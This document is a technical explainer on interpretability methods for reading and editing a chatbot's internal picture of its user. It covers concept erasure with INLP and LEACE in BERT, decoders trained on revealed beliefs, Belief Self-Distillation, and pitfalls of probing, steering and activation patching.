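BERT normally got 94% of the words right when they were visible in the input. A probe could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy.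 Six properties are too few to say much about the correlation in general. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because it clearly shows that a probe can read a property that BERT doesn't need at that point in the network.

Later work confirmed the idea but changed many of the numbers. For the links between words in a sentence (dependency labels), Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from a space with only 768 dimensions, and BERT's accuracy fell to 7%. Random removal lowered it to 12%, so the comparison says little about dependency labels. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with better erasers:

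| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing dependency labels | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP did less damage than random removal here and for fine-grained parts of speech. With the other two methods, erasing the property always did more damage than random removal. Dependency labels seem to help BERT, but their apparent contribution shrank from more than 80 percentage points to between 7 and 15.

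The choice of erasure method can also change where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect in layer 6 and LEACE in layer 11. An estimate of which layers in a chatbot use its user model could be wrong for the same reason.

Canby and colleagues concluded that erasing a property is far less reliable than changing it to another value, and that erasure may not be an effective way to test what a model uses. They tested INLP and one other linear eraser but not LEACE, so their conclusion may understate how well that newer method works. Their conclusion is consistent with Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to take replacement activations from another conversation.

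### When a used state looks unnecessary

If erasing an attribute leaves the answer unchanged, the answer may still depend on that attribute, because the network may have got the same information from somewhere else.

After an edit erases an attribute, the model may still hold a second copy of it, or other components may make up for the loss, as in the case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Later layers may also infer the attribute again. If a user has mentioned her grandchildren, erasing her age at the last token leaves that information in the earlier tokens, where the next attention layer can use it.

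Elazar and colleagues observed such a recovery after erasing information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. New probes trained on the layers after it were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The recovered information may have come from other words, or from the non-linear traces that INLP leaves behind.

Something similar happened when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier that predicts people's professions from these representations recognised the right profession at different rates for women and men, with an average gap of 0.198. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations. A chatbot doesn't retrain during a conversation, but the experiment shows how much correlated information remains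 available after linear erasure.

*LEACE* describes a remedy called *concept scrubbing*, which erases the attribute from every layer. Erasing it in one layer changes the activations in the next, so Belrose and colleagues work through the layers in order. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, compute the second layer from the erased activations, fit an eraser there, and so on. This does not work with INLP, because the damage accumulates until the model outputs gibberish.

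### When an unused state looks necessary

Erasing the user model can also change the answer by removing other information. An eraser is fitted to labels, so it removes whatever correlates with them in its training data. If the rich users in that data mention yachts, erasing wealth also erases part of the network's representation of yachts. The network may then recommend a cheaper hotel only because it lost information about yachts, even though it appears to have relied on a belief about the user's wealth. LEACE doesn't solve this problem, because even the smallest edit that removes everything linearly correlated with the label removes that information too.

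The trade-off that Canby and colleagues measured makes it hard to avoid both errors at once. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) likewise says that more powerful edits may be more complete but also do more unintended damage.

Concept scrubbing shows how large that damage can be. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from LLaMA 7B and measured how badly it then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The score was 0.69 both before the edit and after a random erasure. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older eraser that ignores the correlations between activations. The 3.24 is worse than the 2.90 a model would score using only token frequencies. Anyone who had used only the older eraser would have greatly overestimated how much LLaMA depends on parts of speech.

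Elazar and colleagues check for this error by adding the correct label for each word to the activations after the erasure and retraining the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. Accuracy recovered fully, to 97%, for broad parts of speech, but only to 74% for dependency labels. The check is lenient, since the retrained model ended up better than the original and may have learned to work around other damage.

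A version for user models could avoid retraining. After erasing wealth, researchers could add back the average difference that the erasure had removed, using the same vector for every rich user's conversation. If the model recommended expensive hotels again, a general "rich" signal would be enough to account for those recommendations. If it didn't, the erasure probably removed details such as the yacht.

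### Has anyone erased a chatbot's user model?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full erasure test of a chatbot's representation of its user. Yan and colleagues came closest. They removed one averaged direction per attribute from two to six layers, and named LEACE as a stronger method for future work. They didn't test whether a probe could still detect the attribute afterwards. So when their edit had no effect, as with gender on Llama, the model may not have used the attribute, or the edit may not have removed it.

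A full test would start with conversations in which the attribute isn't correlated with particular topics, so that erasing information about wealth doesn't also erase information about yachts. Researchers would fit LEACE to these conversations and apply it at every layer and every token, including the tokens of the answer as the model writes them. New linear and non-linear probes would then have to fail to recover the attribute, both overall and within each topic. The researchers could then compare the yacht's effect on the hotel price under no erasure, the LEACE erasure, and a random erasure that changes the activations by the same amount.

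After the erasure, the chatbot would still have some picture of the user. LEACE moves every group to the overall average, and an average over mostly male users lies closer to "male" than to "female". If a model already treats users as men by default, the erasure might hardly change its answers to men, even if its representation of gender had been shaping them. The test would therefore have to compare answers between groups of users, because the change in any one group's answers depends on where the average lies.

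## How can a readout be trained on what the model assumes, and not on who the user is?

Researchers usually train a probe on labels that record who the user is, but a display needs labels that record what the model assumes about the user. Suppose 50 women and 50 men talk to a chatbot, and it answers all of the men and 30 of the women as though they were men. A display that reported the chatbot's assumption perfectly would match the users' real gender in only 70 of the 100 conversations. A probe that matched their real gender in all 100 would seem more accurate, but it would misreport the chatbot's assumption in the 30 conversations where that assumption is wrong, which is when a user most needs the display.

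Training a probe on users' true attributes encourages it to detect who the user is rather than what the model assumes, because any trace of the truth in the activations can help it predict the label. For example, a woman may mention something that reveals her gender but doesn't affect the chatbot's answer. If the label is "female", the probe learns to use that detail, and the panel shows "female" even when the chatbot's advice is written for a man.

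Role-played conversations make it hard to tell whether a probe has learned the user's attributes or the network's guess about them. Garg found that the wording of these conversations is enough to reveal the attributes, so the network will probably guess right most of the time, and a label for the user will then also match the guess. With real people, the label and the guess can differ. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes trained on people's reported demographics did poorly. The network may have formed no picture of these users, or one that was often wrong, and true labels can't be used to tell which.

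No dataset records what a model assumes about people, so researchers have to get the readout's training labels from the model itself. Choi and colleagues infer them from its responses to requests where the answer depends on who the user is. Holmov and colleagues ask it multiple-choice questions about the user.

### Labels from the model's answers

Choi and colleagues use the chatbot's revealed beliefs as labels. They add follow-up requests z1, …, zk to a conversation x, each in its own run, and collect the answers. For each answer, a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the attribute the chatbot was assuming, or chooses "none of the above". The revealed belief R(x) is the average or the majority of these judgements.

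The judge gives a probability for each option, and the order of the options can affect it, so the researchers shuffle them:

p(a) = average probability the judge gives to value a, over all answers and orderings

They built three datasets on this principle:

| Dataset | What the model sees | What shows its assumption | Examples kept for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | A system prompt about the user, then a request | The answer to the request | 78,964 of 399,232 |
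| SelfDescribe | A stereotyped self-description by the user | A Wikipedia infobox about the user | 2,666 of 4,000 |
| PRISM | A real conversation | An infobox and an obituary | Gender only |

The training set, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often someone exercises. In one example, the system prompt tells the model that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The judge gets the request and the answer but not the system prompt, so it can't copy the attribute from there.

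Choi and colleagues keep an example only if the judge's most probable value is the intended one and

p(a) > p0(a) + 0.01

Here p0(a) is the probability of the same value when the system prompt is empty. Comparing against it removes cases in which the answer fits the user only by default. Without any information, a model tends to assume that people live in the United States, so an answer that suits an American doesn't show that the model used the system prompt. But the margin of 0.01 is small, and each probability rests on only two sampled answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) reuses the dataset and describes its labels as noisy.

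Only about a fifth of the examples passed the filter for the 8B model, and about a quarter for the 70B model. In the rest, the model may have ignored the system prompt, or the request may not have depended on the attribute.

Choi and colleagues' filter keeps only examples in which the belief revealed by the model's answers agrees with the intended attribute. This excludes labels for beliefs that the answers don't show. But it also leaves the training set without cases in which the model is wrong about the user and the label records its wrong assumption. A display has to handle such cases, and training on them would be the most direct way to make a readout follow the model's assumptions and not the truth.

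PRISM does contain such conflicts. Its conversations come from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who reported their own demographics. But the researchers had difficulty finding follow-up requests that worked. When they asked for a story about the user, Llama almost always wrote about a woman, whoever the user was. They found only two requests without such a strong bias, one for a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for an obituary. They kept the conversations in which the answers to both requests gave the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the 70B model, or for any attribute other than gender.

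An infobox is also an unusual test of what the model assumes in ordinary answers. In SelfDescribe, the researchers start the box and let the model continue after "gender =" or "country =". The model has little choice but to name a value, so the test is closer to a direct question than to a request for clothing advice. The PRISM requests, such as one for the user's own obituary, are a little less direct, but few people ask a chatbot for such things.

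### The decoder

The readout that Choi and colleagues train on these labels is a decoder. It begins as a copy of the model whose activations it will read, which they call the subject model, and it learns in four steps:

1. The subject model processes the system prompt and the request, and the researchers save its activations at the tokens of the request.
2. The decoder receives a row of question marks as long as the request, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
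3. The researchers overwrite the decoder's activations at the question marks with the saved ones.
4. They adjust a small set of added weights so that the correct answer becomes more probable.

If h stands for the saved activations, q for the question and r for the correct answer, training maximises the average of

log p(r | question marks, q, h)

Two other language models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the questions and answers and rechecked that each of the subject model's responses showed the attribute.

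The saved activations come only from the request's tokens, because the system prompt often names the attribute and a decoder could copy it. This precaution is only partial, since attention carries information from the system prompt into those tokens. A decoder may still recover the word "woman" from them without detecting any inference about the user. Like a powerful probe, the decoder might also do some of the inferring itself.

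One version of the decoder receives activations from a single middle layer (layer 15 in the 8B model) at its own first layer. Another receives residual stream activations from every layer, each at the matching layer of the decoder. Transluce has released both, along with versions trained without the test attributes, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Three tests for a readout

Let Â(h) be the value that the readout reports for the activations h, and let R(x; h → h′) be the revealed belief after an edit has changed h to h′. The post defines three measures:

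consistency = share of conversations in which Â(h) = R(x)

control = share of edits towards a value a′ after which R(x; h → h′) = a′

decoder-control alignment = share of edits after which R(x; h → h′) = Â(h′)

Consistency compares the display with what the model assumes in its answers in unedited conversations. Control checks whether an edit that changes the reading also changes the answers. Alignment checks whether the reading still matches the answers after the edit. Suppose the researchers try to change a reading from "female" to "male". If the reading changes but the answers still suit a woman, the readout fails on both control and alignment. If neither changes, control fails but alignment holds, because the reading still matches the answers.

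Choi and colleagues make each edit in 20 small steps and record the probabilities that the decoder and the subject model give the target value at each step. The score is the average product of the two probabilities over the 20 steps, so it depends on how high the probabilities are as well as on how closely they match. If both were 0.5 throughout, they would match perfectly, but the score would be 0.25. A low score may therefore mean that the edit had little effect rather than that the decoder's reading was wrong.

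### Does the decoder report the model's assumption?

For gender on PRISM with the 8B model, the decoder matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of conversations and the user's true gender in 61%. Asking the model directly gave the true gender in 56%.

When the model's assumption about the user is correct, a reading that matches the assumption also matches the truth. So if the 61% and 73% scores come from the same conversations, the 12-point difference comes entirely from those in which the model was wrong about the user. In those conversations, the decoder's reading matched the model's assumption more often than it matched the truth, as a display's reading should. The training set had contained no conversations in which the assumption and the truth differed.

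The 73% is harder to judge by itself, because a display that always said "male" would also do well if Llama usually assumes the user is a man. Holmov and colleagues found that the average user reads as male in this same model.

Choi and colleagues emphasise that the decoder predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' true gender. They take this as a warning against the common practice of training on true labels. The warning is sound, but the decoder and the probe differ in more than their training labels. The decoder is a whole language model that reads every token of the last message, while the probe is linear and reads five tokens just before the answer. A fairer comparison would use two probes of the same design, one trained on true gender and one on revealed beliefs.

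Another of their experiments makes it less clear that the training labels produced the advantage. Decoders they trained on an older, more general set of questions about activations, which wasn't designed for user attributes, did about as well on PRISM and almost perfectly on SelfDescribe. But the older data was worse for steering.

Removing the filter made readings less accurate but barely changed steering. That supports using revealed beliefs, though the unfiltered data contained more poor-quality examples, which could also explain the drop in accuracy.

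Decoders trained on SynthSys generalised better to the other datasets than linear probes trained on the same data. For PRISM users' attributes other than gender, they also beat probes trained on PRISM itself. But the researchers had no revealed beliefs for these attributes and scored every method against the users' true attributes, so this result shows that the decoder is good at guessing who the users are.

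Such scores can be uninformative. For example, the 70B model's decoder matched the true gender of PRISM users 47% of the time, compared with 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was asked a multiple-choice one. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that always naming the most common gender on PRISM scored 49.8%. Without revealed beliefs to compare against, we can't tell whether the decoder misread the 70B model or accurately read a model that is often wrong about people.

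### Good readings and failed edits

For the control test, the researchers use the decoder to find an edit. To change the user's assumed country from Switzerland to Lebanon, they prepare ten questions, such as which language the model thinks the user speaks, with answers that fit Lebanon. They then adjust the saved activations in 20 steps to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. Finally, they put the edited activations back into the subject model and look at what it writes.

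Both decoders' readings changed as intended, but their edits affected the subject model's answers differently. With the all-layer decoder, the answers moved to the target for most pairs of values, though more gradually than the reading. With the single-layer decoder, the reading moved but the answers changed much less. The two decoders had read attributes about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

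Reading every layer isn't enough for control either. A third decoder took its input from the keys and values at each layer, which attention uses to find and pass on information. It read about as well as the residual-stream decoders but steered as badly as the single-layer one.

The all-layer decoder did well on both control and alignment for gender. For the other attributes, it usually changed the answers, but its readings followed them less closely, especially for country. These tests used SelfDescribe, with up to ten examples per pair of values. The gender test measured the probability of the next word in the infobox, so its result concerns how the model fills in a form about the user, not how it advises them.

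An edit found through a decoder is also a biased test of that decoder, because the optimisation selects for whatever changes the decoder's output. So Choi and colleagues tried edits chosen without the decoder. They traced which neurons contributed to the country in the infobox and picked 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They set these neurons to between 0.1 and 0.9 of an extreme value observed on web text, but only while the model processed the user's message. One message was about needing a bowl of kimchi stew every morning. As they strengthened the France neurons, the infobox became more likely to name France, and the decoder's reading followed reasonably closely.

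Here the single-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one, so its failure in the gradient test doesn't mean that its readings are unrelated to the model's answers. It can track a change that already affects those answers, but it is not much help in finding one.

This is close to the test a display needs, which is to change a state that affects the answer and see whether the reading changes too. The decoder had never trained on such edits, which makes its success more convincing. It is less certain what the neurons represent. The researchers chose them for their influence on the word "France" in a box about the user, but the neurons might encode France as a topic rather than a fact about the user. A decoder that detected the topic would follow the edit just as well. It would help to repeat the test with a user whose friend George lives in Paris, and check whether strengthening the neurons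 places the user in France or affects only George.

### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues ask the model about the user instead of searching for suitable requests. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, is based on the idea that if a short list of numbers captures what a model would say about a user, a copy of the model that never saw the conversation should give the same answers when given that list.

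They use two copies of one model and change the weights of neither. The copy they call the teacher reads a conversation. The student sees only a question about the user, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", with lettered options. Two small matrices connect them. The read map A compresses the teacher's activations at the last token of the conversation, in one chosen layer:

v = A h

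In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 entries and v has 128. The write map B converts v back to full size and adds it to the student's activations in the same layer:

h_student ← h_student + B v

The target is the set of probabilities b that the model gives to the options when it sees both the conversation and the question. If b̂ is the student's set, training adjusts A and B to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

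loss = Σ b(a) · log( b(a) / b̂(a) )

The sum runs over the possible values a. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the target probabilities for low, middle and high income are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085 (with natural logarithms). The student has no access to the conversation, so it can reduce the loss only by using the information about the user in v.

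The method needs no labels for real people, so the researchers could train on about 50,000 texts from ordinary chatbot conversations and a collection of adversarial prompts. They covered 13 attributes, of which five are demographic and the other eight include the user's mood, intent and trust in AI.

A model's multiple-choice answers can depend on the wording and on the order of the options, so the researchers averaged over several versions of each question. On average, 72% to 78% of the versions gave the most common answer, depending on the model. For questions about the user's intent, agreement was 92% to 95%, so that label is much more consistent than most.

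Compression reduced accuracy only slightly. Linear probes that predicted the model's answers from v scored 0.66 to 0.68 on the three models tested, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for random vectors. So the read map doesn't improve accuracy if the only goal is a display. Changing the labels matters more, and anyone could do that with an ordinary probe.

The advantage of v appears when researchers edit it. To change "male" to "female", Holmov and colleagues took the difference between the average v for each value, scaled it to length 1, and added it through B at a strength α:

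h ← h + α B Δv

Ordinary steering used the same kind of difference between averages, but in the full activations. For each method, they chose the strength that changed the most answers without too often stopping the model from choosing an option. The table shows how often the edit changed the model's answer about the attribute:

| Model | Edit through B | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
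| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Much of this comes from the write map, B, which learned where in the activations a change would affect the answers. When the researchers replaced B with a random matrix of the same kind and kept v and the edit the same, the learned map did better than the random one for 85 of 86 pairs of values on Llama, 62 on Qwen and 71 on OLMo.

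The edits were not very selective. On Llama, they also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes, which is a higher rate than ordinary steering achieved on the attribute it targeted. Some of these changes are reasonable, since a model that comes to treat a user as hostile should probably also revise its answer about their mood. But a button labelled "income" that also changed the user's apparent education and politics would mislead anyone who wanted to know how income affects the advice.

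The 78% should also be interpreted with care, because the test uses the same kind of multiple-choice question as the training. A and B were trained to reproduce answers to such questions, so it isn't surprising that edits through B change those answers well. For ordinary requests, the paper mostly gives examples. In one, changing the inferred income from middle to low makes the travel suggestions cheaper, and other edits change a story's main character or a film recommendation. The main exception is safety, where changing the user's inferred intent can affect whether the model refuses a request.

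### Stated cues and inferred attributes

Probes trained on explicit cues did badly on natural conversations, and Holmov and colleagues also tried the reverse. Their explicit messages put a sentence such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, and the correct label is the stated attribute. For natural conversations it is again the model's own answer. The scores are averages over the 13 attributes, and guessing gives about 0.34:

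| Model | Explicit probe on explicit messages | Explicit probe on natural conversations | Natural probe on explicit messages | Natural probe on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on natural conversations lost much less when they moved to explicit messages, and on Llama they lost nothing.

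The researchers conclude that stated and inferred attributes can produce quite different internal representations. That is plausible, but the two test sets also differ in length, style and the source of their labels, and an explicit probe can succeed just by recognising four fixed phrasings for each value. Whether or not they are right, a high score on users who state their income is no evidence that the readout works on users who don't.

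Any two of the vectors v also point in nearly the same direction. Their average reads as a man from Europe with a middle income, no politics, a neutral mood and good intentions, though only the good intentions come out with high confidence. Holmov and colleagues call this the default user and suggest that it reflects the conversations they used. A display could usefully separate this default from what the conversation has added, so that users can tell whether the panel would have shown "male" to everybody.

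Beyond the default, the three models arrange users in similar ways. On a standard measure of similarity between representations, where 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored 0.73 to 0.79, against 0.01 for shuffled data. When the researchers rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's, the second model's probe gave the first model's reading in 53% to 54% of the cases where their readings had differed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. They checked this transfer with probe readings, not with the answers a model would write.

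### Two targets that can disagree

When Rosa asked her chatbot about her country, it named the United Kingdom, but it sent her to an American licensing office. The choice of training target therefore affects what a readout would show. A readout trained like Holmov and colleagues' learns to predict what the model says when asked about the user, so it would ideally show the United Kingdom. One trained like Choi and colleagues' would show the United States, which is the assumption behind the advice.

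Other research gives reason to expect such disagreements. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the probabilities a language model stated for its own choices differed from those implied by the choices it made. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' answers about their own behaviour track that behaviour only weakly. Neither study is about users, and Holmov and colleagues avoid one weakness by reading the model's probabilities directly instead of asking the model to state them. But their labels are still answers to a question that most users never ask, and asking it may lead the model to infer the user's income when it would never have considered income while converting miles to kilometres.

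Both readouts take their input from the conversation before anyone adds a question about the user, which is an improvement on TalkTuner's reading probes. But readout A learns to predict the later multiple-choice answer, so it could succeed by detecting evidence from which the model would infer income only when asked.

Revealed beliefs suit a display better, but they are hard to collect. Holmov and colleagues could label nearly any conversation for 13 attributes by using multiple-choice questions, while Choi and colleagues could label real conversations for only one attribute on one model. Revealed beliefs can also vary with the request. The same Llama model wrote nearly all its stories about women but varied the gender more when it wrote infoboxes. A majority vote over several requests would produce a single gender label, which might be wrong for the answer on the screen.

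A revealed belief also needn't come from a user model. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, conversations about luxury travel led Llama to recommend higher salaries, and conversations about budget travel or looking for a job led it to recommend lower ones. A judge could infer from the higher figure that the model assumed the user was well off, and a readout that only detected topics would then pass the consistency test. So causal tests are still needed even if the training labels are changed.

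One way to combine the advantages would be to train a readout on the plentiful multiple-choice labels and test it on ordinary requests. The most useful test cases would be requests where the stated and revealed beliefs disagree. A second way would be to train the readout on revealed beliefs from some requests, such as those about clothes and travel, and test it on others, such as those about money and health. Success on the new requests would be better evidence of a general assumption about the user than a high score on more infoboxes would be.

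### Does passing the tests identify the model's belief?

Choi and colleagues concede that a readout can pass their tests without finding the model's "true" representation of an attribute, if there is one. Many different functions of the activations could match the revealed beliefs and respond properly to the edits tried so far. They set the question aside because they consider predicting behaviour, including under a wide range of changes, enough for most purposes.

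Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a similar problem with probes meant to detect whether a model regards a sentence as true. On any usable set of sentences, "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and believed by most Westerners", and a probe may be detecting one of those instead. They had earlier tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

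They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to different degrees. *Accuracy* means that it is mostly right where we expect the model to be right. *Coherence* means that it is logically consistent and doesn't change with rewording. *Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, and *use* means that the model relies on it to produce its output.

Controlling the model through the readout tests whether the model uses what the readout shows. The readout is judged by whether it is consistent with the model's answers, instead of whether it is accurate about the user. Accuracy about the user is still a useful check in easy cases. If someone has just written "I'm 16" and the readout shows "older adult", the readout is more likely to be wrong than the model.

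Coherence and uniformity could rule out some readouts that pass Choi and colleagues' tests. A decoder that reports a user as retired when asked about employment, and as a teenager when asked about age, probably isn't reading a single representation of that user. Coherence could also help separate expected from unexplained side effects in the 37% leakage from Holmov and colleagues' edits. Changing "adult" to "child" should affect the answer about education, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect the answer about continent.

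Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that stable beliefs can be found in language models from behaviour alone, because the models' behaviour is so limited. They recommend looking inside the models. Choi and colleagues look inside, but they use behaviour to decide what to look for. If the model's answers to different requests imply different users, the revealed belief is an average of several assumptions and may not correspond to any internal state.

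One readout might track the country where the user lives, and another the country most prominent in the conversation. The two will usually agree in SynthSys, but they would disagree about a woman who lives in Lyon and is planning a holiday in Japan. If she asked for a nearby dentist, the model's answer would show which readout had predicted it. Further conversations and edits can distinguish between other competing readouts in the same way. If two readouts matched the model's answers in every such case, a user looking at the panel would have no reason to prefer either, although a researcher might still want to know which one describes the network's computation.

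## Why can a readable profile have no effect, and a successful edit mislead?

TalkTuner's more accurate probes were worse at steering, and Choi and colleagues' single-layer decoder read attributes well, but edits based on it hardly changed the answers. This may be because the direction a probe uses to read an attribute can differ from the direction the network uses to store it.

### Reading, storing and using an attribute

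Suppose two values inside a chatbot depend on the user's wealth, s, and on how formal the message is, n:

x1 = s + n

x2 = n

A probe that reads only x1 will confuse rich users with formal ones. The best probe computes x1 − x2, which equals s, so its weights are (1, −1). The negative weight cancels the formality in x1 and doesn't mean that x2 holds anything about wealth.

If a user becomes one unit richer and stays equally formal, x1 rises by one and x2 doesn't change. So the network stores wealth along (1, 0), but the probe reads it along (1, −1).

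Now suppose the next stage of the network chooses a hotel on the basis of x1 + x2, which equals s + 2n. Richer users get more expensive hotels. But steering along the probe's weights at strength α gives

(x1 + α) + (x2 − α) = x1 + x2

and the hotel stays the same, however large α is. The probe's reading, meanwhile, rises by 2α. A panel built on this probe would show the user's wealth correctly, and the network would really use that wealth. Yet a button that pushed along the probe's weights would change the number on the panel and nothing else.

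The same push can also produce an effect that wealth doesn't have. If the next stage uses only x2, wealth doesn't affect the choice of hotel, but steering along (1, −1) does, because it changes x2.

| What the next stage uses | Does wealth affect the answer? | Push of α along (1, −1) | Push of α along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | Yes | No change | Rises by α |
| x1 − x2 | Yes | Rises by 2α | Rises by α |
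| x2 | No | Falls by α | No change |

Only the push along the storage direction gives the right result in every row.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers had been treating the weights of their classifiers as maps of where the brain represents something. The paper gives a way to convert reading weights w into a storage direction a, using the covariance matrix Σ of the recorded values:

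a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

If wealth and formality are independent and each has a variance of 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then Σw is (1, 0) and wᵀΣw is 1, so a is correctly (1, 0). The difference between the average activations of rich and poor users points the same way. But if the rich users in the training conversations also write more formally, both directions will include some formality, because neither method removes correlations in the data.

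Steering along the difference between the averages, as well as along the probe's weights, would help test a real panel. So would swapping in the entire state from a conversation that differs only in the attribute. If the full swap changes the hotels but steering along the probe's weights doesn't, the attribute may well matter, and the researchers have steered in the wrong direction. If the full swap doesn't change the hotels either, there is no sign that the attribute affects the answer through that location.

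### Readable from the start of training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading with steering in Pythia, a family of open models. The study covers six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints saved between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. For four families of tasks, Xun trained a probe to predict a target variable from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations. Xun measured how much this changed the model's score for the designated answer relative to its score for the best alternative, and compared the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length at the same place.

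From step 1,000 onwards, the probes scored 0.99 or above at every model size, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Steering along the same directions did no better than random pushes in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering moved the answer the wrong way. The one success, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would look significant by chance, so these five exceptions are not strong evidence of a real effect.

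Xun concludes that the networks write the variable into their activations more and more strongly while later layers use it less and less. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew 57-fold during training, with no matching growth in the effect of steering. But by the end of training, the models' answer scores separated the two values of the variable at 0.909 in the 12B model and 0.968 in the 2.8B model, so these models must have been using some information about it. More likely, they used it along a different direction from the one the probe read, as with x1 + x2.

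The start of training is a better example of a readable state that has no effect. The probe was already nearly perfect, possibly because the prompt's wording made the information easy to recover, but the 12B model couldn't yet use that information to answer. Its answer scores started at 0.524, barely better than guessing.

The steering results are limited evidence about dashboards because all the tasks contrast answer formats and none involves a user attribute. Xun also tested only one simple kind of edit, adding a single direction at a single place, though making it stronger didn't help. In the 6.9B and 12B models, random pushes typically moved the score by 0.029 and 0.033, more than the largest average effect of steering anywhere in the study (0.016), so a null result in those two models is weak evidence. A smaller replication on two OLMo 2 models found the same pattern, but weaker.

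The study does show that a probe can be near-perfect even when the corresponding edit has no detectable effect. Anyone who finds this with a user profile should also report the smallest effect the test could have detected. A panel's income reading might seem to have no effect only because random edits of the same size change hotel prices more than income normally would.

### A patch that creates its own route

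An edit can also succeed without revealing how the network works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that returns its input, a number x. Its three internal values are (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3. So h1 contains x but doesn't affect the output, h2 could affect the output but is zero for every input, and the output comes entirely from h3.

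Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in activations from a run on the input 5. As in the hotel example, patching a direction replaces only the part of the activations that lies along it.

| What we patch | Internal values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2, each with its own value from the other run | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
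| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch transfers the full effect, although neither h1 nor h2 carried it. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√2 along the unit direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Adding this component to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in h1 to change h2, which affects the output, but h1 and h2 are not connected in an ordinary run.

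A chatbot could have a direction that distinguishes women from men but no later layer uses. It could have another direction that would make its advice more cautious but has the same value for both groups. If researchers patched along the sum of the two, using a woman's conversation as the source, the chatbot's advice to a man would become more cautious. They might conclude that the chatbot gives women more cautious advice because it has inferred their gender, even though in ordinary use it gives both groups the same advice.

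An automated search can find such a direction even if nobody intends it to. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains a direction or subspace until patching it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The training rewards this effect but doesn't check whether the network normally uses that direction or subspace to produce it.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "Mary and John went shopping. John gave the bag to". The model should continue with "Mary", which requires information about which position holds the name that isn't repeated. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for this information in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. They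 also searched the residual stream after the same layer. The figures show how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name each patch removed. Above 100%, the model preferred the other name on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
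| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

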